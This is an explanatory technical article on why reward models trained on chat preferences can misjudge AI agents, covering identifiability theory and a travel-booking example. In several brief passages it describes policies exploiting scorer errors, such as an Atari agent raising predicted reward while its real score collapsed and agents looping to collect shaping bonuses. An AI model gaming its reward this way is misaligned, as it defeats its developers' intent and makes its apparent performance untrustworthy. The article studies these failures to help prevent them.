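# Language-model reward models in new deployment contexts

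## What reward models do and how their setting can change

A reward model is a learned function that scores a language model's outputs and should give higher scores to those people prefer. Developers need one because people cannot grade every output a language model produces in training, and nobody knows how to write a formula for a helpful answer. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) set out the general programme in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*. In their approach, one model learns from human feedback what to achieve, and another learns how to achieve it by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical reward. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler and colleagues (2019) trained a language model this way, with people picking the best of four candidate texts.

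A reward model learns from a limited set of human judgments and then scores material that nobody has judged. Leike and colleagues listed this among the main difficulties of reward modelling. Machine-learning models typically give meaningful predictions only on inputs like their training data, but a reward model has to be right about behaviour that the model being trained has not yet tried. A difference between the data a model learned from and the data it receives in use is called a distribution shift. The shift can be large when a reward model built for chat has to grade an agent, a language model that searches, makes payments, or writes and runs code over many steps.

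### Learning from pairs

A training example usually consists of a prompt x, two answers y1 and y2, and a person's choice between them. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang and colleagues (2022) had contractors rank four to nine answers to each prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs. They then removed a language model's last layer, which turns its internal state into words, and trained the model to output a single number, the score r(x, y).

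A formula from the statistics of paired comparisons, the Bradley-Terry model of 1952, connects scores to choices:

P(y2 beats y1) = σ(r(x, y2) − r(x, y1)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ turns any number into a probability. A gap of zero gives 0.5, and a large positive gap gives a value close to 1.

Suppose a user asks how to get from Lisbon to Porto. Answer 1 is "Take the train." Answer 2 adds how long the trip takes and where to buy a ticket. A half-trained reward model scores them 0.4 and 1.6. The gap is 1.2 and σ(1.2) is about 0.77, so the model predicts that 77 people in 100 would pick answer 2. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the answer a person actually picked. If the person picked answer 2, the loss is −ln 0.77, or about 0.26, and the update widens the gap a little. If the person picked answer 1, the loss is about 1.46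 and the update narrows the gap, with a gradient more than three times as large.

Lambert stresses in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the formula uses only the difference between two scores, so scores of 100.4 and 101.6 give the same result as any other pair 1.2 apart. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that adding a constant C(x), which can differ between prompts, to all the scores for prompt x doesn't change the fit to the data. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their scores so that answers written by their own contractors averaged zero, but they applied the same shift to every prompt, so the offsets between prompts remained.

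### What developers do with the scores

In reinforcement learning the language model becomes a policy, a rule for choosing actions, and training adjusts it to earn higher scores. The usual objective is the average score minus a penalty:

average of r(x, y) − λ · KL(policy ‖ starting model)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's output probabilities have moved from those of the model it started as, and λ sets how heavily that movement is penalised. The penalty is meant to stop the policy from drifting towards outputs that score well only because the reward model is wrong about them. Its strength varies a good deal in practice. Bai and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, set λ to 0.001 and suspected that they could have dropped the penalty. Eisenstein and colleagues note a further weakness,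 which is that the penalty keeps the policy near its starting model even though the answers that people judged generally came from some other model. Ouyang and colleagues used the simplest possible setting, in which the policy writes one response to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and the episode ends.

Best-of-n selection doesn't train the policy further. The policy generates n answers to one prompt, and the developer keeps the one the reward model scores highest. This limits how far the output distribution can move, since its KL divergence from the original policy is at most ln n − (n − 1)/n, or about 1.8 nats for n = 16. Because all n answers share a prompt, adding the same constant to all their scores doesn't change which one is kept.

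Developers of agents also use scores as a filter. They run an agent many times, discard the runs that seem to have failed, and train a model to imitate the rest. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes this as standard practice for language-model agents. In *VSearcher* (2026), a project on search agents, a language model checked the final answers of runs with up to 30 tool calls each, and the 1,301 runs that passed became training data. Such a filter ignores how the agent reached its answer, and it also discards the correct steps in failed runs. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* reports a manual review of 20 failed software runs that classed at most 24% of the steps as mistakes, so its method uses a critic model to mark individual steps as fit or unfit to imitate.

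### Kinds of scorer

The model described so far is a scalar reward model, which takes one response or one run and outputs one number. Scalar models take little compute to run and often perform well on familiar material, according to the comparison in *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026), but their output doesn't include a reason why one answer is better than another. Some are trained on outcomes instead of pairs. In *SWE-RM*, Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) trained a scorer for software agents to answer YES or NO to whether a run had fixed the problem, and used the relative probability of YES as the score. Because such a score refers to success and not to a comparison between responses, it does not have the free offset of a Bradley-Terry score.

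An LLM judge is a general language model with written instructions for grading. It needs no training on preferences and has broad knowledge, though *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* describes such judges as prone to stylistic shortcuts. The prompt that Lambert reproduces from an influential chat test tells the judge to ignore the length of the answers, their order and the names of the assistants, probably because its designers feared these would sway it. Generative reward models, which developers train to write out an assessment before giving a verdict, fall between the scalar model and the LLM judge.

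A process reward model scores intermediate steps. Lambert describes the common version, in which people or programs label each step of a solution as correct, neutral or incorrect, and the model learns to predict the label at the end of each step. The label applies to the step itself, so a step can be correct even if it doesn't lead to a solution. For agents, the steps are actions, and one mistake can cause others. *ToolPRMBench* (2026), a test set for step scorers, therefore includes both single errors inserted after a correct history and errors from complete runs, in which earlier errors have led to later ones.

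### A chat scorer meets a travel agent

The running example is a company that has a scalar reward model trained on pairs of chat answers, many of them about travel. The company now builds an agent that books trips and wants to grade it with the same reward model. A user writes, "Book me a refundable return flight from Lisbon to Warsaw, arriving before noon on 14 May, under €300." The agent calls a search tool, receives a list of fares, places a hold, gets an error, tries again, pays and reports back. Among other changes, the reward model's input is now a trajectory, the full record of user messages, agent messages, tool calls and tool results.

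| What changes | In the chat training data | In the booking deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Questions about sights, visas and packing | Orders with a budget and a deadline |
| Responses | Paragraphs of advice | Plans, actions and a closing report |
| Context length | A page or two | Long fare tables and error messages |
| Number of turns | A short exchange | Many steps, with the user changing dates halfway |
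| Action format | Words only | Tool calls with airport codes and dates |
| Dynamics | The answer ends the matter | Holds expire, cards fail, prices move |
| Policy | The chat model that wrote the training answers | A new agent, which keeps changing as it trains |

The standard division in the literature is between prompt shift and response shift. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) uses "prompt shift" for cases where the prompts come from a different distribution, and "response shift" for cases where the prompts are unchanged but the responses come from a different source, such as another model. The other shifts in the table are mostly finer divisions of these two, and they seldom occur alone. For example, a tool call is a new kind of response, and it usually also adds turns and length.

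Length is a problem partly because a reward model can read only a limited number of tokens (word fragments). In Shum and colleagues' work, only 12.5% of the software runs fit within a limit of 32,000 tokens, but 99.5% fit within 128,000. Multi-turn conversations are a new setting only if the training data lacked them. Bai and colleagues' preference data consisted of whole conversations, and their reward model was somewhat more accurate on the first exchange than on later ones, across which its accuracy was nearly constant.

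A change in dynamics, the rule that determines which state follows an action, is the easiest to miss. Suppose a call named "hold" used to reserve an airline seat for free, but the airline now charges the card immediately. The agent's call should get a different score even though its text is the same. Unless the tool's description or reply mentions the charge, the reward model's input is unchanged.

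A new policy can shift the reward model's inputs even when the company changes nothing else. Bai and colleagues collected almost all their comparisons from models with 52 billion parameters, so answers from much smaller models tended to fall outside the reward model's training distribution. Reinforcement learning can cause the same problem by itself. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that alignment changes the distribution of the reward model's inputs while its training data stay fixed, and that the inputs move toward whatever the reward model overrates. Leike and colleagues reproduce an early case from Atari games in which an agent trained against a frozen reward model earned higher and higher predicted scores while its real game score collapsed.

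### Accuracy, calibration and precision

Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in which the reward model gives the higher score to the answer people preferred. Random guessing gives 50%, and the highest achievable accuracy is often well below 100% because people disagree. In a study by Ouyang and colleagues, contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Reward models predicted the choices of contractors in their training data with 72.4% accuracy, and those of other contractors with 69.6% accuracy. An accuracy of 70% can therefore be nearly as good as possible on pairs that people disagree about, though it would be mediocre on clear-cut ones.

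Calibration asks whether the stated probabilities come true. LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, take the larger of the two Bradley-Terry probabilities as the scorer's confidence in a pair. They sort the pairs into ten bins by confidence and compute the expected calibration error:

ECE = Σ (share of pairs in the bin) × |average confidence in the bin − accuracy in the bin|

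A useless reward model can have a calibration error of zero. If it gives every answer the same score, its confidence is 0.5 on every pair, and it is right half the time when ties are broken by a coin flip. Calibration error therefore has no chance level that separates skill from ignorance. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) describes a scorer for machine-learning agents with an average confidence of 0.89, an accuracy of 54.5%, and a calibration error of 0.345. Rescaling all its confidences with a single constant fixed the calibration, but the scorer still picked the wrong candidate almost as often as the right one.

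For a scalar model trained on success and failure, calibration has a more direct meaning: about 90% of the runs that score 0.9 should have succeeded. Shum and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning depends on this, and that selection tests don't reveal it. They compared two scorers that were almost equally good at picking one run out of many, with gains of 4.7 and 4.5 percentage points. Training went smoothly with one scorer but collapsed with the other. The scorer that led to the collapse had about three times the calibration error. It was also worse at separating successful from failed runs across all tasks, measured by the probability that a random success outscores a random failure (chance is 0.5 here too). Two scorers are a small sample, and because they differed in both respects, it is unclear which weakness caused the collapse. The comparison does show that a scorer can do well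 at best-of-n and still fail in training.

Precision, the share of accepted runs that truly succeeded, matters most when a scorer is used for filtering. *AGENTREWARDBENCH* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) uses it as the main measure because every wrongly accepted run teaches a mistake to the next agent trained on it. A scorer that accepted runs at random would, on average, have a precision equal to the agent's success rate. In the paper's data, experts found that one agent succeeded on 42.3% of the tasks in one set of web tasks, and another on 9.2% in a harder set. A precision of 45% would therefore be barely above chance for the first agent but nearly five times chance for the second.

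Precision also moves when the scorer does not. *ProRe* (2025), on agents that operate apps through the screen, describes the situation with two numbers, the agent's success rate a and the judge's accuracy c. If the judge is equally accurate on successes and failures, then

precision = a·c / (a·c + (1 − a)(1 − c))

If the travel agent succeeds on 20% of its bookings and the judge is right 80% of the time on both successes and failures, the judge's precision is 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.16), so half of the bookings it accepts are failures. If the agent's success rate rises to 60%, the same judge's precision rises to 86%. A drop in precision after the agent or task changes is therefore weak evidence by itself that the judge has become worse.

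### Four possible causes of a wrong score

Suppose two runs of the travel agent reach the scorer. In one, the agent books the right flight and writes "Done, reference attached." In the other it leaves the fare unpaid in the basket and writes a warm, detailed confirmation. The scorer ranks the unpaid run higher. (Judges do make this mistake: Lù and colleagues found one that counted groceries in a shopping cart as bought.)

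The chat data may not have shown whether payment matters. If no training pair contained a payment, a reward function that values payment and one that ignores it fit the data equally well, and a million more such pairs would not distinguish them. This would be a limit on what preference data can determine in principle. Alternatively, the data may have contained enough evidence, but the reward model learned a shortcut feature such as a friendly tone, which is imperfect learning. The reward model may also be unable to judge the run, because the payment step fell outside its context window or because it cannot interpret a fare table. Finally, the labels may have been wrong because the people who compared the answers rewarded confident prose without checking it.

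The cause of a reward model's error can rarely be identified from a single case. Bai and colleagues found that their reward models strongly favoured a fluent, subtly false account of American elections over an honest "I don't know". They suspected a response shift, since people had written both answers and the reward models had trained only on text from models. Limited knowledge of elections would also explain the result, as would a preference among contractors for answers that sound thorough. The broader question is which of these causes accounts for the failures of reward models in new settings, and in particular how many of those failures come from the formal limits of preference data. The answer matters because the causes need different remedies. More preference pairs of the same kind can reduce errors of learning, but they don't help with situations that such pairs never contain, and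 they reinforce the mistake if the labels are wrong.

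## What preference data cannot determine

When several reward functions fit every possible preference pair equally well, even unlimited data of the same kind cannot show which one is true. This is called partial identifiability. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) works out how far it extends for the main kinds of data from which people learn rewards. The paper treats each kind of data as a function that takes the true reward as input and outputs everything such data could ever reveal, for example the probability of every possible preference. Reward functions with the same output form a group, and the data cannot show which member is the true one.

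Each use of a reward function also sorts reward functions into groups that give the same result. If a developer only wants the best policy, for example, two reward functions with the same best policies are interchangeable. Ambiguity in the data therefore does harm only when the data fit two reward functions that lead to different results in use. An ambiguity that was harmless in a chat model can become harmful in an agent, even though the data are the same.

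### Offsets between prompts

The simplest ambiguity is the prompt-level offset, the constant C(x) that cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula. It makes the zero level of the score arbitrary for each prompt, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out. If the travel company's reward model gives 2.1 to an answer to a question about trains and 1.3 to an answer to a question about visas, the training pairs contain no evidence that the first answer is better. The data also do not determine the scores of answers far from the labelled ones, which the model extrapolates.

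Preference data make two items' scores comparable only if a chain of comparisons connects the items. *ResponseRank* (2025) recalls the classical condition for a fixed list of items: the data determine all the scores up to one shared constant if the comparisons link every item to every other. If people compare poems only with poems, the data cannot determine how poems score relative to other kinds of text. The same problem arises in chat data, where people compare only responses to the same prompt. A neural network still produces scores on a common scale, because it uses the same parameters for all prompts, but the comparisons provide no test of that scale. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that Bradley-Terry training recovers the true preference probabilities if scores can represent them, but the proof covers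 only pairs that have some chance of appearing in the data.

Offsets are harmless in reinforcement learning with one response per prompt, as in best-of-n selection. The policy that maximises the score minus the KL penalty gives each answer a probability proportional to its starting probability times exp(r(x, y)/λ). An offset multiplies these values for every answer to a prompt by the same factor, which cancels when the probabilities are normalised. Offsets do matter if a filter keeps every run scoring above 0.7, because they determine which prompts supply most of the training data.

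Labels other than preferences can determine the offset. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) models the value of each answer as having a mean and a spread, and proves that preference pairs alone cannot determine the two. With added labels for whether single answers clear two fixed thresholds, the data determine both for the kinds of answers they cover.

### Potential shaping

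Applying the theory to an agent requires a description of how one step leads to another. The standard one is the Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, dynamics that give the probability of each next state, a reward for each step, and a discount rate γ. The return of a run is the sum of its rewards, with a reward that arrives t steps later multiplied by γ^t. For the travel agent, the state is everything on record so far, the action is its next message or tool call, and the next state includes the tool's reply.

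Potential shaping changes the reward without changing which policies are best. It starts from a potential Φ, which assigns a number to every state and zero to every state that ends the run. The new reward is

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where s is the current state, a the action and s′ the next state. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed that R′ and R have the same optimal policies. The reason is that the potentials cancel along a run. The agent gains the potential of a state on entering it and pays it back on leaving. Over a complete run only −Φ(s0) remains, where s0 is the starting state, and every run from that state contains the same term.

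Klassen's lecture slides on that result, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), illustrate it with a bicycle that must ride to a goal. Each move has a reward of −1, and reaching the goal earns 100. To speed up learning, a designer adds a bonus of 3 for every move towards the goal. Moving forward then earns 2 and moving back earns −1, so the bicycle gains 1 per round trip and does better by riding back and forth forever than by arriving. If the designer instead uses a potential that rises by 3 at each position towards the goal, moving back subtracts an extra 3 and the round trip loses 2, as it did before the change. Klassen also cites a 1998 experiment in which the faulty kind of bonus made a simulated bicycle circle its starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

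The prompt-level offset is a special case of potential shaping. When an episode consists of one response, it starts at the prompt x and ends in a state with potential zero. Shaping therefore adds −Φ(x) to the score of every answer to x, which is an offset with C(x) = −Φ(x). The two are no longer equivalent when an episode has several turns.

The course notes *Reward Shaping* trace the basic result on potential shaping to work by Porteus in 1975. In 1999, Ng and colleagues added a partial converse, that any other additive change to the reward can produce worse policies unless one assumes more about the environment. This is important when a reward has to work in environments that its designer does not know. In a single known environment, many more changes are safe, and Skalse and colleagues describe all of them.

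### Redistribution and the unconstrained region

Reward can also move between the possible results of one action without changing the action's expected reward. Suppose the travel agent's "hold" call succeeds 80% of the time, and the true reward is 1 for success and −1 for failure. The call's expected reward is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. It is also 0.6 if both results get 0.6, or if success gets 0.5 and failure gets 1, even though the second of these rewards failure more than success. Skalse and colleagues call any change that preserves the expected reward of every action *S′-redistribution*, after the symbol for the next state. Whether a change preserves expected reward depends on the dynamics. If holds start to fail half the time, the three versions give the call expected rewards of 0, 0.6 and 0.75.

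The last ambiguity is that data cannot limit the reward for situations that never occur. Skalse and colleagues express this as a *mask*, a set of transitions on which the reward may take any value. In their theorems, the mask covers transitions that no run from a starting state can reach, because unlimited data would contain all the others. Real datasets are finite, so the set of situations they leave unconstrained is much larger. For example, agents can make payments, but if the chat data contain none, the data do not constrain the reward for making them.

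### What unlimited comparisons of runs would fix

Theorem 3.9 of Skalse and colleagues covers the kind of agent data closest to preference labels. A person sees two complete runs and chooses one, with errors that follow the Bradley-Terry formula applied to the runs' returns. According to the theorem, unlimited comparisons of this kind determine the reward up to arbitrary changes on unreachable transitions and *k-initial* potential shaping, in which the potential has the same value k in every starting state.

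The proof takes one run as a reference. The logarithm of the odds that people prefer another run to it is proportional to the difference between the two returns, so the comparisons determine every return relative to the reference. The reference's own return remains unknown, so all returns are known only up to a shared constant. Two reward functions give returns that differ by such a constant exactly when the functions differ by k-initial shaping and the mask.

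Starting states must share the value k only if the data compare runs that begin in different states. Preference data for language models normally pair answers to the same prompt, so they don't link one starting state to another. The potential can then differ between prompts, and the reward can again have a separate offset for each prompt.

If people could also compare fragments of runs, preference data would determine more about the reward. By Theorem 3.8, unlimited comparisons of all possible fragments determine the reward of every possible transition. The proof compares a single step with a fragment of no steps, whose return is zero, so the odds of preferring the step give its reward directly. It is hard to imagine a labelling task that asks people to compare a tool call with an empty fragment.

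These theorems rely on human error to show how far apart two returns are. The more often people choose the worse of two runs, the closer the returns must be, and without errors the choices would reveal only the ranking. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with a safe action that earns a reward of 0 and a gamble with equal chances of winning and losing, where a loss earns −10. The gamble is worth taking if a win earns 11 but not if it earns 9. In both cases, a person who never makes a mistake ranks the win first, the safe result second and the loss third, so the ranking does not reveal which action is better.

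If people's errors follow the Bradley-Terry model, comparisons can in principle distinguish the two cases. At the usual scale, people would choose the safe result over the win about once in 60,000 comparisons if the win is worth 11, and about once in 8,000 if it is worth 9. No one collects that many labels for a single pair. Training has to estimate these probabilities by pooling similar pairs, so the estimates depend on which pairs the model treats as similar.

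The ambiguities in Theorem 3.9 do not affect the optimal policy as long as the environment stays the same. Skalse and colleagues conclude that noisy comparisons of runs contain enough information to find that policy. Potential shaping therefore does not explain why a reward model fails in a new setting unless something else also changes.

### When the dynamics change

Theorem 4.2 of Skalse and colleagues shows that a reward function can be equivalent to the true reward in training and still fail severely when the dynamics change in deployment. For any choice of expected rewards for the actions whose results have changed, some reward function has exactly those expected rewards in deployment and is equivalent to the true reward under the training dynamics, up to S′-redistribution.

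The proof solves two equations for each action. Suppose that holds succeed 80% of the time in training and 79% in deployment, and that someone wants the call to have an expected reward of −5 in deployment instead of about 0.6. Let u be the reward for success and v the reward for failure:

0.80u + 0.20v = 0.6

0.79u + 0.21v = −5

The solution is u = 112.6 and v = −447.4. Two different probability distributions always give equations with a solution, however close they are.

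Skalse and Abate (2024) strengthen the point in the follow-up work *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They prove that if data cannot detect redistribution, then after any change in the dynamics the data still fit rewards that are as far apart as possible, on a distance that tracks the worst-case loss from using the wrong reward (Theorems 52 and 53). In their example, an agent moving right on a grid goes straight one time in three and slips diagonally up or down the other two. A reward of −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each diagonal to the right averages 1, the same as a reward that simply favours moving right. On a grid without slipping, the first reward penalises moving right while the second still favours it.

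The theorem shows that such a reward exists, not that training is likely to find it. When the dynamics have barely changed, the reward needs extreme values, here 112.6 and −447.4. If rewards must lie between −1 and 1, a drop of one percentage point in the success rate can change the expected reward of the call by at most 0.02. Skalse and Abate describe their definitions as a worst-case analysis, and add that the learned reward may well be close to the true one if the true reward is simple and the learning method favours simple rewards. After a large change in dynamics, however, even an ordinary reward can fail in practice, as the search example below shows.

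Theorem 4.2 also applies only to data computable from a *Q-function*, which gives the expected return of taking an action in a state and then following some policy. An expected return averages over the possible next states, so one cannot recover from it how the reward is divided among them. In the standard models, expert demonstrations are data of this kind because the expert chooses actions by their expected results.

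A person comparing complete runs may see one in which the hold succeeded and another in which it failed, and their preference depends on the rewards of those particular results. Skalse and colleagues list such comparisons among the data that detect redistribution. The strong result therefore does not apply to preference labels on runs whose tool replies people can read. It does apply to a step score trained on how often runs succeeded after a given step, since that frequency estimates a Q-function.

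For comparisons of runs, the remaining danger under new dynamics is the mask, the part of the reward that the data leaves undetermined. For example, the new tool may often give a reply that the old tool never gave, and the data does not determine that reply's reward. Skalse and colleagues note that no guarantee is possible if the two environments reach very different states, and that the learned reward then depends mostly on the learning method's inductive bias, its built-in tendency to prefer some solutions to others.

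Data from more than one environment can reduce the ambiguity. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) summarises recent results showing that, under a standard assumption about how experts choose, demonstrations from two sufficiently different sets of dynamics are enough to resolve it. The paper proposes a method for choosing the dynamics in which to ask for demonstrations.

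### A search tool that stops working

A score that works perfectly in training can fail in deployment. For example, an agent receives a question and can either guess, which earns a true reward of 0.4, or search and then answer, which earns 1 in total. Rewards are not discounted. In training, the search tool always returns useful results.

A step score gives 0.8 to the search, 0.2 to the answer that follows, and 0.4 to guessing. The totals are correct, at 1 for searching and answering and 0.4 for guessing, so training with this score leads to the right policy. Then the company connects the agent to a tool that returns nothing. The true reward for searching and answering is now 0, because the answer has no basis, but the step score still gives 0.8 to the search call. Even if it gives 0 to the answer that follows, the useless search scores higher than guessing, 0.8 to 0.4.

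The score looks as though it came from potential shaping, and in training it equals a shaped reward. Let the potential be 0.8 when useful results are on record and 0 in every other state. The table shows what happens when the potential is calculated from the state that actually follows.

| Step | True reward | Shaped reward, using the actual next state | Step score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, results come back | 0 | 0 + 0.8 − 0 = 0.8 | 0.8 |
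| Answer from the results | 1 | 1 + 0 − 0.8 = 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Search, nothing comes back | 0 | 0 + 0 − 0 = 0 | 0.8 |
| Answer without results | 0 | 0 + 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 |
| Guess | 0.4 | 0.4 + 0 − 0 = 0.4 | 0.4 |

With the shaped reward, the failed search has a total of 0, so guessing scores higher. A poorly chosen potential wouldn't change this. If the state with an empty result had a potential of 0.5, the search would gain 0.5 and the answer would then lose 0.5. Skalse and Abate prove more generally that two rewards produce the same preferences over all probability distributions of runs exactly when they differ only by potential shaping and multiplication by a positive number. Any dynamics and policy together produce such a distribution, so potential shaping is safe whatever the tool does, as long as the discount rate stays the same.

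The step score fails because it has absorbed the old dynamics. It gives credit for the results that a search used to bring, and it does so when the agent makes the call, without checking the reply. In the notation of Skalse and Abate, a score of this type has the form

R(s, a) + γ · (average of Φ(s′) under the old dynamics) − Φ(s)

This is as harmless as ordinary shaping within the training environment, but when the dynamics change, the average is out of date and the next step no longer cancels it.

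Making the score depend only on the state and action does not remove the problem. It rules out S′-redistribution, because the score can no longer vary with the next state. But Skalse and Abate warn that this helps only if the true reward does not depend on the next state either. In the example, the value of a search depends on what it returns.

Comparisons of complete runs can expose a step score that has absorbed the training dynamics, provided the tool sometimes failed in training. Suppose it failed in 10% of the training runs. Such a step score gives the search 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The expected total for searching is then 0.72 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.9, which is correct, so the error cannot be detected from data on expected returns. It can be detected when people compare a failed search with a guess. The true returns are 0 and 0.4, so about 60% of people should choose the guess. Under the step scores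 of 0.72 and 0.4, about 58% would be expected to choose the failed search. With enough such pairs, training would expose the error. In the original example, the tool never failed in training, so those pairs do not exist and the reply falls in the unconstrained region.

Shaping protects decisions based on the total reward for a run, but not necessarily decisions made one step at a time. In the example, if useful results had a potential of 0.3, the shaped reward would be 0.3 for the search and 0.7 for the answer. An agent that compared only the immediate rewards would guess, even with a working tool. According to Klassen's slides, using the optimal expected return as the potential makes learning easy. The shaped reward then measures how far each action falls short of the best one. This is called the advantage, and some step scores are meant to estimate it.

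### When the discount rate changes

The formula for potential shaping includes a discount rate, and the potentials cancel only if that rate is the one in use. Skalse and Abate prove that if potential shaping at one discount rate leaves the data unchanged, the data do not determine the optimal policies at any other rate (Theorem 54). They also show that the rewards consistent with such data can again be as far apart as possible (Theorem 55). Both results assume only that actions have some influence on what happens next.

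Their example has three states. The agent can go directly from the first to the last or pass through the middle one. Suppose the direct route earns 1, and the longer route earns 0 and then 1.5. With γ = 0.9, the longer route is worth 1.35, so it is better. Now suppose we add 9 to the reward for the longer route's first step and subtract 10 from the reward for its second. With γ = 0.9, these changes cancel, since 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0. Without discounting, they lower the longer route's value from 1.5 to 0.5, so the agent takes the direct route, even though the longer one is still better under the true reward.

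Comparisons of complete runs cannot determine this reward either. They can detect some potential shaping, but by the theorem on complete runs, they cannot detect shaping whose potential is zero in the starting state, as it is here.

Preference data for language models often cannot determine the discount rate. Knox and colleagues observe that the best-known applications learn from single-step segments, in which a whole response counts as one step. The first reward has a weight of γ^0 = 1 whatever γ is, so the preferences are the same for every discount rate. A company that turns a chat scorer into a scorer for long tasks has to choose a rate on some basis other than its data.

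People may not discount future rewards at a constant rate. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, consider someone who buys a gym membership because exercising seems worthwhile, then goes home instead of exercising because the effort is now close and the benefit still distant. They show that the behaviour of such agents is generally not enough to identify the right policy. Their result concerns inferring rewards from actions and does not directly estimate the error in preference labels.

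### Adding scores over turns

The simplest offset is a constant c added to the reward of every step. Knox and colleagues show that comparisons between segments of equal length cannot determine c, because it adds the same amount to both segments' total rewards. The constant also has no effect on the best policy if all runs have the same length. But many tasks end when the agent succeeds, and in these the constant can change the best policy. Suppose an agent in a grid receives a reward of -1 for each step until it reaches a goal. The best policy is to reach the goal quickly. Adding 2 to every reward makes each step worth +1, so the best policy becomes to keep moving and never reach the goal.

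Knox and colleagues report that the problem made the usual preference model perform catastrophically in their grid tasks of variable length until they added a stopgap. They suspect it is one reason researchers often force all runs to have the same length. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) adds 50 artificial pairs to each dataset to compensate for the problem. Comparisons of complete runs with different lengths would also reveal the constant, because the constant would then favour the longer run.

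A chat scorer has a separate offset for every context, which can distort decisions even when all runs have the same number of turns. Suppose a user asks the travel agent for a flight to London without naming an airport. The agent can ask which airport or book at once, and the true rewards for that turn are 0.2 for asking and 0.5 for booking. If it asks, the user names the airport and the agent's best next reply earns 0.9. If it books at once, the user complains that the airport is wrong, and the best reply, an apology with a new booking, earns 0.3.

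The reward model has learned every difference between replies correctly, but its scores have an offset of 0.6 in the complaint context and zero in all others.

| First action | True total | Total of the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Ask which airport | 0.2 + 0.9 = 1.1 | 0.2 + 0.9 = 1.1 |
| Book at once | 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8 | 0.5 + (0.3 + 0.6) = 1.4 |

The offset doesn't change the comparison between replies to the complaint. If a reply that blames the user has a true reward of −0.2 and a score of 0.4, the apology, with a score of 0.9, is still favoured by the same margin as under the true rewards. A test of pairwise accuracy on replies to the same context would therefore show no error. But the agent's first action determines whether the user complains, and training on the sum of the scores would teach the agent to book at once, which would cause complaints.

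This offset differs from potential shaping, which would have subtracted 0.6 from the booking that led to the complaint, bringing the total back to 0.8. The training pairs don't allow that subtraction, because they fix the difference between asking and booking in the first turn at 0.3. Each context has its own free constant, and nothing in the previous turn cancels it.

The company can avoid the problem by scoring each complete run once, as a single response to the original order. All runs for that order then have the same prompt and the same offset. However, the reward model then has to judge a long record of messages and tool calls, which its chat training may not have prepared it to do.

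### Telling the causes apart

All these theorems assume that people choose according to the learning method's model of choice. Labels may depart from that model in ways that more labels do not reveal. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) separates three influences on a choice: the reward, the labeller's attention to it, and a default that operates without attention, such as picking the longer answer. In the paper's model, the log-odds of a choice equal the attention times the difference in reward, plus the default.

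Suppose 73% of labellers prefer a long itinerary to a short one, which gives log-odds of about 1. The long one may be better by 1, if labellers give the difference their full attention and have no default preference. Or it may be worse by 1, if their attention is 0.5 and their default favours the long one by 1.5, since 0.5 × (−1) + 1.5 is also 1. The paper proves that any candidate reward can fit the comparison probabilities if the defaults are free to vary. This ambiguity exists on familiar data, before any shift in deployment.

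People may also base their preferences on something other than the sum of rewards. Knox and colleagues compare two short clips of a car. In one, the car speeds towards a wall but has not hit it yet, and in the other it escapes a crash with a scrape. The first clip has the higher sum of rewards so far, but most people would presumably prefer the second. In their experiments, a model based on how far each clip departs from the best decisions predicted human choices better than a model based on summed reward. A method that assumes people compare summed rewards can therefore fit the labels well and still learn a different quantity from the one its designers intended.

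A reward model can learn a shortcut feature because its data are ambiguous or because its training is imperfect. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) explains how Bradley-Terry training can overweight detail or a polite tone. A label shows which answer won but not why, so if most winning answers are detailed, the model may give detail more weight everywhere. If every winning answer in the data is also the more detailed one, the pairs cannot separate detail from quality, and the error is a problem of identification. If enough of the winning answers are less detailed than the ones they beat, the data can separate the two, and the error comes from training that failed to use this information. The error looks the same from outside in both cases, but examining the training set can help classify it.

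The table lists observations that would favour each cause. Several causes can be present at once, and some tests can point to more than one. For example, disagreement between training runs that differ only in their random seed can indicate an unconstrained region or noise in training.

| Cause | Observation that would point to it |
|---|---|
| Prompt-level offset | The scorer ranks replies to one context correctly but goes wrong when someone adds scores over turns or compares them across prompts. Absolute labels on a few single replies correct the error. |
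| Absorbed dynamics | Errors begin when a tool changes its behaviour while the agent's calls keep the same text. The score for a call stays the same whatever the tool returns, and the errors stop when the old tool comes back. |
| Unconstrained region | Errors gather in situations with no counterpart in the training data. Models that agree on familiar data disagree there, and a modest number of correct labels from those situations brings them into line. |
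| Shortcut feature | Changing only the length or tone of an answer changes its score. Pairs that set the feature against real quality reduce the effect. |
| Limited ability | Errors persist after training on many correct labels of the same kind. They shrink with a more capable model, a longer context window or a simpler presentation of the run. |
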